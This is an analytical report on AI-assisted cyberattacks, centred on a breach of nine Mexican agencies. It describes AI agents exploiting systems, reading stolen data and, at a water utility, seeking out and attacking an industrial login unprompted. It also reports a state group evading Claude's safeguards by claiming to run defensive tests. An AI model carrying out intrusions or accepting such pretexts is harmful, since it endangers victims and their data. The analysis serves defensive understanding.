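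A criminal working alone could already rent much of a team. Ransomware groups such as Conti supply the software to outside attackers, called affiliates, who break into the victim's network and share the ransom. Affiliates can also buy access to a network from a broker. Gray and colleagues found 17 Conti payment addresses that showed how the money was divided. The most common split, at nine of them, gave Conti 20 percent and the affiliate 80. An affiliate who bought access and rented the software would still have to move through the network and find the data, which are the tasks in which Claude Code helped the operator most. So AI was most useful for the part of the job that was hardest to rent, though the affiliate's large share probably paid for risk as well as for this work.

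Conti is a poor comparison for the work that Gambit likened to a team of analysts, which was reading and sorting what the intruder had collected. Check Point Research's list of Conti's departments has no separate one for this. A ransomware group doesn't have to understand most of what it steals, because the victim will pay to get the files back or keep them private. Someone who wants to forge tax certificates has to find the right database and work out what its columns mean. An intelligence agency that steals foreign records has the same problem and employs analysts, so a state group would be a better model for that part of the work, though leaks as detailed as Conti's are much rarer for state groups.

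### How many hours the AI saved

Assume, purely for illustration, that a human analyst needs 20 minutes to write one of GPT-4.1's 2,597 reports. The whole set would then take about 866 hours, or 22 forty-hour weeks. Three analysts working full time could have finished it during the seven weeks of the campaign. The result changes a lot with the number of minutes:

| Minutes per report | Total hours | Forty-hour weeks | Analysts needed to finish in seven weeks |
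|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 216 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 433 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 866 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 2,597 | 65 | 9.3 |

The same reports could be the work of one analyst or nine, depending on how long each report takes. Five minutes might be enough for one that lists a server's open ports, while an hour might be too little for one that explains how to get from that server to the next.

The bigger problem is that no human team would have written these reports. A human intruder would have searched each machine for passwords and large databases, made a few notes and moved on. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of more than eight reports per server because an extra report cost the operator almost nothing, so the number of reports doesn't measure how much human work it saved.

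Counting servers is therefore more realistic. At 20 minutes for each of the 305, one person would need about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. At an hour each, the reading would take nearly eight weeks, slightly longer than the campaign lasted. A determined person could have done it alone, but would have had little time left for anything else.

The operator also needed tools. If a programmer took an hour to write each of the 414 recovered scripts, again only an assumption, that would add 414 hours. With an hour per server, the total is about 720 hours, or seven weeks of work for two or three people. This may be too high, since a human intruder would have used ready-made tools in place of many of the scripts. But the estimate counts only hours, and GPT-4.1 may have found a password on the two-hundredth server that a tired person would have missed.

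### Large thefts by one person before AI agents

In July 2019 a hacker emailed Bulgarian news organisations to announce a theft from Bulgaria's tax authority, the National Revenue Agency. The data covered about 6.1 million people, according to Fakti's *The court again returned the case against the owner of "TAD Group"* (2024), in a country of about seven million. Roughly two million of those people were dead, so tax registers can include dead people, which makes the 195 million records at Mexico's SAT less puzzling. The attacker got in through a little-used service for VAT refunds, using SQL injection, a well-known technique of typing database commands into a website that expects ordinary text. Experts who examined the stolen data said the hack wasn't complicated (Michigan Public, 2019). Some of the files dated from June 2019, so the attacker was still copying data within about six weeks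 of the announcement, but it is unclear how long the whole theft took.

Police arrested Kristiyan Boykov, a 20-year-old employee of a cybersecurity company, who at first denied the attack. It took years to settle whether he acted alone, and the answer is still not completely firm. BTA's *Three Charged with Revenue Agency Hack*, a Bulgarian news agency's report from that July, names the company's owner and its commercial director as the other two accused. Prosecutors accused them of inciting the offence, so even on the prosecution's account only Boykov carried out the attack. The case against the director was dropped. Fakti's *The court closed the case regarding the leaked data* (2024) reported that a court closed the owner's case in November 2024 because it found no crime. Boykov received a suspended nine-month sentence in July 2025 under a plea deal, according to ImmuniWeb's *Former UK's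 National Crime Agency Intelligence Officer Sentenced* (2025), a weekly crime roundup. A plea deal tests the evidence less than a trial does. Still, some officials had first suspected Russia, and the only person convicted was a junior employee of a local firm.

The evidence for a lone attacker is much stronger in the theft of data from the American bank Capital One the same year. A jury convicted Paige Thompson of seven federal crimes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*), and prosecutors charged nobody else. She took personal information on more than 100 million people, a firmer figure than any for the Mexican breach.

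Thompson was highly skilled in cloud computing. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* describes her as a former engineer at Amazon Web Services, the company whose rented computers held the bank's data. FOX 13 Seattle's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud* reported that she built a tool to find customers' badly set-up accounts, then used those accounts to download data from more than 30 organisations. The station dates this to 19 July 2019, the day Capital One confirmed the breach, but she had taken the bank's data over about two days in March.

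The attack on Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, required a wider range of skills. In July 2015 a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, files and source code. The following year, Fisher posted an account claiming to have carried out the attack alone in about 100 hours. The work included reverse-engineering a network device's software to find an unknown flaw, then moving through the company's backups and Windows network. By that account, one person did the jobs of Conti's reverse engineers, coders and offensive team. But the account comes from the attacker, and no court has tested it because nobody has publicly identified Fisher. Hackers have reasons to understate the help they had, including pride and the wish to protect friends.

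Even excluding the Hacking Team theft, the other two show that before AI agents existed, one person could steal personal data on most of a country's population, or on more than 100 million people. Both of those attackers worked with computers for a living, so neither case suggests that a beginner could have done it.

### Guacamaya and the defence ministry

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, a group of activists calling itself Guacamaya released material from the Mexican defence ministry, and the president confirmed the theft. The files, mostly emails and their attachments, came to about six terabytes, roughly forty times the 150 gigabytes reported for the breach carried out with Claude.

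Guacamaya presented itself as a collective and also took emails from the armed forces of several other Latin American countries. This doesn't show that attacks on this scale need a team, because a group can carry out a job that one person could have done. The number of its members is unknown, and copying a mail server in bulk takes a lot of time and disk space but not necessarily many people.

Understanding the emails did take many people. Guacamaya shared the files with journalists and researchers, who spent months searching them for stories. The operator in the later breach had no newsrooms to help and used GPT-4.1 for the first reading. This is the best historical support for Gambit's comparison with a team of analysts. Before AI, large thefts often left the thief with far more material than one person could read, so others read it or most of it went unread.

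### Nine agencies in about seven weeks

Thompson took data from more than 30 organisations, while this operator compromised nine in about seven weeks. Her case weakens the argument that the earlier attackers hit only a single organisation, though a defender of the premise could still argue that they were skilled.

But breaching nine different networks is more impressive than breaching thirty similar accounts. Her victims rented computers from the same company and had made similar mistakes in setting them up, so one tool could find and exploit them all. The Mexican agencies had separate networks, with systems ranging from Oracle databases to the software that ran Jalisco's virtual machines. After getting into the tax authority, the operator still had to learn most of a new network at the civil registry.

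Fisher's figure gives a rough estimate of how much more. If each agency had taken 100 hours, all nine would have taken 900. One person working 60 hours a week would work 420 hours in seven weeks, less than half of that. On these numbers, the operator would have needed at least one more person without AI, and probably two.

But 100 hours is probably too high an average for the Mexican agencies. Fisher spent much of that time finding an unknown flaw, whereas this operator used published ones. The operator also went much deeper into some agencies than others. A lone attacker who had concentrated on SAT and the Mexico City civil registry would have obtained nearly as many records. At 40 hours per agency, all nine would have taken 360 hours, which one very hard-working person could manage.

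The speed would also matter less if nobody was going to catch the operator, because a human working alone could then have spread 1,000 hours over six months. Check Point Research observed that all the attacks in its 2026 digest, including this one, came to light through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, never through the victims' own controls. A lone operator might therefore have been able to stay inside these networks for six months, though every extra week would have given someone another chance to notice.

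### What is left of the premise

If the premise is that getting such a result used to need a team, it is false as a general claim about large data thefts. Thompson's case is enough to refute it, and Boykov's conviction involved the same kind of target as SAT. A narrower claim, that no one person without AI had ever broken into nine separate government bodies in seven weeks, might be true, but establishing it would require searching many more cases. Even then, it would not show that such a breach needed a team.

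If the claim that such work used to need a team is about hours, it is probably true, but the team would have been small. The AI systems seem to have saved the operator the work of one to three people over the seven weeks. The larger figures come from counting reports that no human would have written.

Whether the work required a team's expertise is harder to judge, because it depends on the intruder. Fisher, if the account is true, had most of the range of skills this campaign needed, and there have always been a few people like that, who would have needed more time but not a team. Before AI agents, someone with this operator's moderate skill and patchy knowledge would have had to find partners, pay for help, spend months learning or settle for less data. The premise is therefore largely true for an intruder of middling ability, and this is the sense in which AI most plausibly replaced other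 people.

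## How much weak defences explain

A moderately skilled hacker has less need of a team if the targets are easy. A rival explanation of the breach is therefore that the Mexican agencies had neglected their computers, so a patient hacker could have carried it out with or without AI, and the AI systems deserve less credit than they got in the headlines.

Portnox, a company that sells network access controls, argues most bluntly that AI made the attacker faster but "did not make the attacker able to do things that were previously impossible". Portnox has a commercial interest in this argument, as the title of its post, "The Mexico Government Breach Is a Portnox Case Study", shows. But the post draws on Gambit's technical report, and Gambit conceded much of the point.

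### The agencies' weaknesses

The weaknesses Gambit found were ordinary. The agencies had left known flaws unpatched, kept using unsupported software, reused passwords or stored them in plain text, separated their networks poorly and monitored them little.

The operator had exploits for 20 published flaws, and most such exploits work only where nobody has installed the fix. The most likely named example of a missing fix is at Mexico City's health department, where SOCRadar lists an exploited server running Zimbra, an email system that organisations host themselves. SOCRadar doesn't identify the flaw, so a fix may not have been available. It also counts unsupported systems among the causes of the breach, but doesn't name the agencies that ran them.

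Michoacán's state government is the clearest case of bad password storage. The operator took 2,000 user accounts there with passwords in plain text. A well-built system keeps only a scrambled version of each password, which a thief has to crack before using it. A thief can use a plain-text password at once, including on any other system where the same person chose it. According to Portnox, the operator got into cloud databases with passwords found in configuration files, and into neighbouring servers with passwords cracked from one server, though Portnox doesn't say at which agencies.

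The tax authority, SAT, is the example of poor network separation. Portnox writes that the operator moved across 305 servers there "largely unimpeded". In a well-divided network, someone who breaks into a public web server can reach only the few machines that server needs. But SAT may have many more than 305 servers, and the published accounts don't give the total, so it is hard to tell how open the network was.

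Jalisco is the clearest example of poor detection. The operator controlled both management consoles of the state's virtual servers and 37 of its 38 database servers, and planted hidden software in 20 agencies. That much activity should have set off an alarm. The state government denied the breach, and if it was sincere, the denial is also a sign of poor monitoring.

Hackread reports that Gambit's researchers instead emphasised speed, saying the attacker moved faster than human security teams could match. That is believable for the forty minutes at SAT. Speed explains much less about the following seven weeks, when a slow but attentive team would have had plenty of time to notice something.

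### What Gambit conceded

According to Portnox, Gambit concluded in its report that the underlying vulnerabilities "were all addressable through standard security controls". VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives a milder version, in which such controls would have "reduced the attacker's room to operate". Both list patching, dividing up networks and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour. But VPN Central also lists changing passwords regularly, where Portnox lists doing away with passwords. Portnox sells passwordless security, so VPN Central's list is probably closer to the original.

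The concession is credible because it goes against Gambit's interest in promoting recovery over prevention. It is also consistent with Gambit's February argument that prevention could never have ruled out the attack. An organisation can close any particular hole, but one with hundreds of servers will usually miss a few, and an attacker can start from just one of them.

Gambit conceded less than Portnox suggests. Every flaw had a remedy, but the agencies may not have been able to apply every remedy in time, and the operator might not have given up if they had. Some systems are also hard to fix. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said utilities have equipment that is difficult to patch and that nobody can simply switch off.

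### The Monterrey water utility

Monterrey's water utility seems to have been better defended than the other victims, and the operator got less out of it. It is also the case where Claude's output most clearly went beyond what the operator knew.

The server that Claude singled out on the utility's office network ran vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. It also hosted a platform for monitoring and controlling that equipment through a web page that anyone on the office network could open. A server like this could provide a route into the utility's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

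According to Dragos, Claude identified the server as a bridge within hours of the first access to the office network, though nobody had asked it to look for one. The login page required a single password, which Claude judged a promising way in, but none of its guesses worked.

Some accounts overstate the attack on the industrial systems, which ended at a login page. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) calls it a "strike" in its headline. OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* (2026), a news brief, more accurately says that the AI "had no luck".

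### What Claude added at Monterrey

Dragos introduced its full report on the case, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by writing that "the adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge" and that "the AI provided it." OT is operational technology. This is the campaign's best evidence of AI substituting for skill, because the operator apparently didn't know there was anything to ask about, whereas elsewhere they might have already known what Claude told them and saved time by asking.

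A quick web search for "vNode" would have shown what the product does. But the operator would first have had to notice the unfamiliar name among everything else on the network and think it worth looking up. A person hunting for identity records would probably have scrolled past it. Claude's search wasn't that narrow, and checking one more server took very little effort.

Claude also studied the vNode documentation. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. He was talking about attacks on American utilities later in 2026, but Claude gave the hacker the same kind of shortcut.

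This worries Dragos because far more attackers know how to break into office networks than into industrial ones, and an AI that points out industrial systems could lead many office-network attackers to targets they would otherwise have missed. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, likewise expects a larger pool of attackers in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. If both are right, skill substitution here affects who attacks, even when the attacks themselves are simple.

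But Claude helped only with the early steps. A specialist in attacking control systems can do much more than find one and try to guess its password. The specialist would also know which settings to change, how the pumps would respond and how to keep the utility's staff from noticing. Claude might have helped with that too, but the attempt ended too early to tell. Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey case supports that claim only as it applies to finding a target.

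The AI's method was also ordinary, since password guessing is an old technique. Dragos says current models don't give attackers new capabilities against industrial systems. A better specialist might have looked for a flaw in vNode itself or stolen the password from an engineer's computer. Dragos doesn't report that Claude tried either, though Claude may have done so without leaving a trace in the recovered files.

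### Why the utility held out

SOCRadar reports that the operator tried several methods of spreading through the utility's network, but the network resisted them. SOCRadar credits stronger patching, better maintenance, tighter control of passwords and SMB signing. SMB is the system that Windows computers use to share files, and signing adds a cryptographic signature to each message. This makes it much harder for an attacker to intercept one machine's login and use it on another. Some standard attacks on Windows networks depend on reusing logins this way, and they fail against signed connections however quickly an AI can set them up.

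These reasons concern the office network and don't directly explain why the passwords failed at the industrial login page. Dragos gives no reason for that failure. The utility may have replaced the factory password with a strong one, and if so, that change alone may have stopped the most alarming part of the campaign.

A later series of attacks suggests how much such a decision can matter. In the summer of 2026, intruders locked staff out of water and wastewater controls in more than 30 Minnesota communities. Palo Alto Networks' *The Water-Sector Reckoning Is Here* (2026) reports that they reached internet-connected controllers and got in with weak or default passwords, in several cases using a flaw for which the manufacturer had no patch. Trying obvious passwords had failed in Monterrey but worked in Minnesota, although the equipment and probably the attackers were different.

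The Monterrey utility did better than the tax authority, but it was still far from secure. Dragos calls the compromise of its office network "significant", and the operator took 8,500 procurement and bidding records. Oasis Security also found a text file containing database passwords for a regional water system. If that system was the Monterrey utility's, the finding fits poorly with SOCRadar's praise for how the utility handled passwords.

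The same operator used the same AI against the utility's better-maintained network and got much less. This is not a controlled comparison, because several things besides the defences varied. Portnox comes close to treating it as one when it writes that the hardest organisations to breach were those that already had the right controls.

The operator wanted identity data, and a water utility has much less of it than a tax authority or a civil registry, so the operator may have put in less effort there and left sooner. A small haul from Monterrey might also mean only that there was little worth taking. None of the published accounts gives the hours or prompts the operator used on each victim, which would help settle this.

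Explaining the outcomes by weak defences also risks circular reasoning, because nobody inspected the nine networks and ranked them before the attack. Researchers learned about the utility's defences largely from the attacker's own files, after they knew how the attack had turned out, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to find practices that seem to explain it. SMB signing is less open to this objection because a network either requires it or doesn't, but some of the agencies that fell may have required it too.

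Trend Micro observed that the attacker gave up on some well-defended targets. This is consistent with what happened at the Monterrey utility, so that case probably wasn't a fluke. Defences very likely made a difference, but one partial success among nine victims isn't enough to measure how much.

### Old weaknesses and a new tool

The obvious objection to blaming weak defences for the breach is that Mexican agencies had been vulnerable for years. If their defences were as bad in 2023 as in 2025, weak defences alone can't explain why one operator got into nine agencies in the winter of 2025–26. Something else must have changed, and the arrival of capable AI agents is the natural candidate.

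There is good evidence that the weaknesses were old. *Weak regulation leaves Mexico vulnerable to cybercrime* (2022), an analysis published three months after the theft from the defence ministry, criticised the ministry for giving no details of the attack and predicted that training enough security specialists would take a long time. CloudSEK describes an earlier breach in which the Mexican Mafia, a hacking group, published the login details of 162,439 users, including accounts from the social security institute and the education ministry. The group's spokesman, Pancho Villa, said the breach had taken "10 to 15 minutes" because the systems were old and unpatched. Hackers often boast, but the group did publish the login details.

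The government had only begun to respond. According to Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, Mexico published a national cybersecurity plan on 4 December 2025 that set benchmarks but created no new policies or laws. The operator's first session against SAT came 23 days later.

Attackers also seem to have expected old flaws to remain unpatched. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group behind Operation Escaneo, the later campaign in Mexico, kept exploits ready for security appliance flaws dating back to 2022. The group would have had little reason to maintain an exploit for a three-year-old flaw if every likely victim had fixed it.

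The reply is weaker than it looks, because the earlier breaches also show that attackers were already exploiting these weaknesses without AI agents. The Chronus leak of January 2026 is a more recent example. Rescana, another security company, traces it to systems that private firms had built for state bodies, that the government itself called obsolete, and that nobody had properly shut down. Rescana doesn't mention AI. Automated tools had also made it easy to find unpatched servers and test stolen passwords long before language models could help.

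AI reduced the work needed after finding a weakness. A scanner can find a known flaw in a server, but someone still has to adapt the exploit to that server, work out what the machine does and decide where to go next. According to VPN Central's summary, Gambit argues that AI reduced the cost and complexity of working across several targets at once. VPN Central also relays an example from the news site Dark Reading, in which an AI system set to check some stolen passwords went on to list identities and try other ways in. A hurried human with a weak password might have stopped after getting into one account.

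Making attacks quicker matters most for less attractive victims. A skilled hacker with limited time would always have considered attacking the federal tax authority, but might not have spent two weeks learning the Michoacán state government's systems to get 2.28 million property records. Such an agency could get by with poor security because attacking it took more work than it was worth. If AI cuts those two weeks to two days, the agency loses that protection, even though its computers haven't changed.

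Diana Kelley of Noma Security described the same effect to Axios, again about utilities. She said AI lowers the "time, cost, and expertise needed to take advantage of weaknesses that already exist". On this view, weak defences and AI are compatible explanations, because AI helps attackers exploit the weaknesses.

### Why both causes can be necessary

An invented example shows how robbing nine agencies could require both AI and weak defences. Suppose the operator works 60 hours a week for seven weeks, or 420 hours in total. Suppose also that a badly defended agency takes 100 hours to rob without AI and 45 with it, and that a well-defended one takes ten times as long in both cases. If defences are weak, the operator can rob nine agencies with AI but only four without it. If defences are strong, the operator can't rob any, even with AI, because the first would take 450 hours.

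In this example, AI accounts for five of the nine breaches and weak defences for all nine. Those can't be shares of one total, since they add up to fourteen. The question of what percentage of the result was "due to AI" therefore has no good answer, just as you can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. It can be true both that patching would have prevented the breach and that it wouldn't have happened on this scale without Claude.

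The real cases are messier, but they can be sorted in the same way:

| | No known use of AI | AI used |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | The Mexican Mafia's "10 to 15 minutes" breach; the Chronus leak | SAT; Michoacán |
| Better defences | Hacking Team in 2015, by the hacker's own account | The Monterrey utility, with a small theft; the targets that Trend Micro saw the attacker abandon |

The top row shows that large thefts from neglected systems don't require AI. The Hacking Team breach suggests that defences don't decide everything, since a very skilled person apparently got in without AI by finding a previously unknown flaw. The operator in Mexico doesn't seem to have been that skilled, and Claude's help didn't make up for that in Monterrey.

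Weak defences are a strong explanation for the number of records taken, but a weaker one for the number of agencies breached. Nearly all the records came from SAT and the Mexico City civil registry, and a competent hacker working alone might well have taken most of them without AI, given poor enough security and a few more weeks. But the attack spread across nine separate bodies in seven weeks, and the operator had to learn many of the systems along the way. Weak defences made each break-in possible, but AI is probably the main reason that one moderately skilled operator had time for so many.

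## Whether other attacks and experiments show the same

Since late 2025, security companies and AI developers have described several attacks in which AI did much of the technical work. Most of the attackers seem to have been skilled already, so these cases are mainly evidence that AI lets skilled attackers do more in the same time. The best evidence that AI can make up for missing skill comes from an attack on firewalls during the same weeks as the Mexican breach.

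### A less skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, in over 55 countries. Amazon's security staff found the attacker's files and described them in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post on the blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

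The attacker scanned the internet for firewall login pages that the owners should have hidden, then tried commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Each firewall's settings file contained a map of the network behind it and passwords that the attacker could recover. The attacker used these to enter some of the networks and copied the complete credential databases of several organisations. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files for ransom.

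AWS attributes all this to an individual or small group and rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium. That rating is more useful than anything published about the operator in Mexico, because AWS based it on how the attacker failed. The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't compile custom exploits, debug failed attempts or find another way in when a plan failed. In their notes, the attacker repeatedly recorded patched services, closed ports and flaws that didn't apply to the target, and conceded that one victim's main systems were "well-protected".

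AI clearly supplied knowledge this person lacked. It produced step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and scripts in several programming languages. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach machines the attacker couldn't get into. AWS thinks an operation of this scale would previously have needed "a significantly larger and more skilled team".

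The count of 600 devices overstates how far AI replaced skill. Password guessing doesn't need AI, so AI probably mattered more after the attacker got in, and at that stage the attacker often failed. Some of the devices also belonged to the same organisation, and AWS doesn't say how many networks the attacker explored.

The firewall attacker's trouble with debugging is puzzling, because at Mexico's tax authority Claude repaired its own exploit code about once a minute. The difference may be that Claude Code ran the commands and read the error messages itself. If the firewall attacker was copying commands out of a chat window, the AI would have seen an error only when the attacker pasted it in. AWS doesn't name the AI products, so this is a guess. If it is right, AI can replace more skill when it can run commands and read the results itself.

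### Attackers who were already capable

The person behind Bissa, a system for breaking into websites in bulk, needed less help. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), an analysis by intrusion investigators, describes an open server with more than 13,000 files. Bissa scanned millions of internet addresses for React2Shell, a flaw in software that runs many websites, and its logs list more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Bissa then collected configuration files where programmers often leave passwords and access keys.

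The evidence that one person ran Bissa is stronger than in most of these cases. The scanner sent an alert about each success to a private Telegram chat whose only members were the scanner's bot and one human. Other people could still have helped without getting the alerts.

The DFIR Report credits the operator with technical competence and a clear understanding of how to turn mass scanning into valuable access. The operator used Claude Code to read the scanner's code, work out why it had missed targets, review test results and plan improvements. This looks like how an ordinary programmer uses AI, and the gain was mostly in throughput. The scanner got into over 900 organisations by repeating one exploit, much as Paige Thompson's cloud tool had worked on more than 30 in 2019. The use of Claude Code to explain the scanner is slight evidence the other way, because an operator who needs that help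 may not have written the code.

iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* names the analysts as Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. They work for different companies, so the account depends less on a single vendor than Gambit's account of the Mexican breach did at first.

Gambit published a second detailed study in August 2026, on a Russian-speaking affiliate of the ransomware operation Aurora. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* says the study draws on six weeks of logs of an operator directing Cursor, a programming agent, inside ten organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet and that its tasks included scanning networks and attacking the certificates that computers use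 to prove their identity. The agent did not always achieve its objectives.

*AI Made the Aurora Ransomware Crew Faster, and Your Recovery Window Shrank* (Salem, 2026) reports an estimate by Gambit's Eyal Sela that AI had made the attackers 30 to 50 percent faster. That is not close to letting one hacker replace a team. If he meant that they did 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in an hour, one person with AI could do the work of 1.5 people at most. If he meant that each job took 30 to 50 percent less time, one person could do the work of up to two.

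Sela's number is a judgment based on reading the logs, with no comparison group, so it could easily be too low or too high. It is lower than the rough estimate for Mexico, where AI seems to have saved the operator the work of one to three people. A ransomware affiliate probably gains less from AI because they have less unfamiliar data to read than the operator in Mexico did.

The number of attackers in the Aurora case is uncertain. OODA Loop refers to an operator and Salem to a crew. The victim counts also differ. OODA Loop reports that Reuters confirmed at least seven breached companies among the ten in Gambit's logs, while Salem says Reuters identified six. CloudSEK, which analysed the same exposed server over a longer period, counted more than 20 targeted organisations in nine countries. Gambit is unlikely to have misread the basic facts, because Reuters examined the chat data itself,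 as eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) also mentions.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) came out in November, six weeks before the first break-in in Mexico. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group told Claude it was a security company doing defensive tests, then used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that only "a subset of these intrusions succeeded".

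The attacker in this case was a state-backed group, which presumably had specialists available, so the case can't support the claim about one unskilled hacker, although it is sometimes grouped with the Mexican breach. It does bear on the narrower question of how much of an attack AI can carry out. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm that summarised the report for clients, puts Claude's share at 80 to 90 percent.

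Like the 75 percent in Mexico, that figure depends on what counts as a unit of work. Paul, Weiss writes that Claude did its share "independently", while a section of Anthropic's full report is headed "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". Both descriptions can be accurate if people chose the targets and approved each stage while Claude worked out the details.

A sceptic can also object that the account comes from Anthropic, which describes the victims only by type, so outsiders can't easily ask them what happened. Anthropic had a reason to downplay the incident, since its product had helped spies, but also a reason to exaggerate it, since running a cyberattack shows how capable Claude is. These motives may not balance, so it is safest to accept that the campaign happened and that Claude did most of the hands-on work, and to treat the percentage as Anthropic's estimate.

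### A hundred companies for $5,000

The most recent case is the closest to the headline claim. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops on 25 September 2026. By mid-October the hacker's AI agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites of more than 100 companies, apparently using both the Chinese model DeepSeek and Claude Code. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

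The agents used Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents on one problem. *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland's 2026 report for the security company NorForge, explains how it works. The user gives each project a starting point and a goal. The agents post every fact they discover to a shared board, decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

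A successful break-in took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them would come to 2,300 hours of agent time in three weeks. A person working full time has about 120 hours in that period. An agent may get much less done in an hour than a human, because agents repeat themselves and wait for slow servers. But even if a human expert had needed only a quarter of the time, the successful break-ins alone would have kept almost five people busy, and experts would also have spent time on the thousand or more sites where the attack failed. This is a gain in throughput equal to the work of a team, and it is much clearer than the gain in Mexico.

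The cost estimate is less certain. Fagerland put spending on the models at roughly $5,000, or $50 per success, but EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that the exposed dashboards contained no usage totals to check the estimate against. It also leaves out servers and the operator's time.

The number of victims comes largely from the agents' own records, which may include false successes. NorForge confirmed one claimed intrusion itself, according to EconoTimes. Reuters contacted the companies. The appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged intrusions, the farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating. These replies make it likely that many of the other claims are true, though perhaps not all. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took,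 if any. Breaking into a shop's website is a smaller achievement than taking over a tax authority's internal network, and SharkNinja said its affected site carried only product support information.

As in Mexico, the accounts disagree about how many people were involved. Reuters refers to one hacker. Fagerland uses both "this group" and "this actor", and links 14 dashboards and more than 1,100 projects to it. One person could run 14 dashboards, particularly with the automated system he describes for feeding in targets, so the evidence fits either one person or a group.

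None of these accounts assesses the operator's skill, and it can't be judged from the short instructions, since experts can be brief too. According to the typical task that Fagerland translates, the listed shops are real, have between 200,000 and 1.5 million in traffic, and have passed an automated check that customers can place orders. Someone had to choose those filters and set up the check, which suggests some experience in running this kind of business, though an AI could have written the code.

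Fuentes (2026) opens *Con 5,000 dólares y la IA*, an article in the Mexican business magazine *Expansión*, by saying that the hacker needed neither a team of specialists nor hours of searching for flaws. That fairly describes the labour, but the hacker did benefit from other people's expertise, since Cairn's author had already built the difficult part and released it for free.

Other attackers have had less success with similar tools. In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker who let DeepSeek search for targets, find exploits and start attacks without human help, but the break-ins with confirmed effects came from manual work. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) reports that the attacker scanned more than 460 targets and breached at least three organisations. AI widened the attacker's search, but breaking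 in still took a person with hacking skills.

The table sets out the five main cases.

| Attack | Attackers | Assessed skill | What AI did | Result | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A state-sponsored group | No rating, presumably high | 80 to 90 percent of the operation, by Anthropic's estimate | About 30 targets, some breached | Anthropic |
| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | One person or a small group | Low to medium | Planned attacks and wrote tools | More than 600 devices | AWS |
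| Bissa, 2025–26 | Apparently one | Technically competent | Debugged and improved the scanner | More than 900 break-ins | The DFIR Report |
| Aurora affiliate, spring 2026 | One or a few | No rating, but used to ransomware work | Scanned and attacked networks under direction | At least six or seven companies | Gambit, with chat data reviewed by Reuters |
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | One person or a group | No rating | Nearly all of the break-in work | More than 100 companies, mostly by the agents' own record | Fagerland and Reuters |

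Only the firewall case combines few attackers, low skill and a large result, and its result was large mainly because so many firewalls had bad passwords. The other cases either are evidence of throughput or give no information about the attackers' skill.

### Which attackers researchers find

These cases are a poor sample of attackers who use AI. Researchers learned about the firewall attacker, Bissa, the Aurora affiliate and the online shop campaign because the attackers had left servers or dashboards open to the internet, as the operator in Mexico had. In Unit 42's July case, the AI agent exposed the attacker's files by mistake, according to CybersecAsia. GTG-1002 is the exception, caught by the company whose model it was using.

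Suppose, for example, that 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers use AI, and that 5 percent of the skilled and 40 percent of the unskilled leave a server open. Researchers who find attackers through these open servers would find 5 skilled and 40 unskilled ones. They would conclude that almost nine in ten AI-assisted attackers are unskilled, when the real share is half.

The bias could therefore make skill substitution look more common than it is. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open dashboards, but said such attackers presumably know how to secure one. Some of the dashboards he found required a login, and he couldn't see what their owners were doing.

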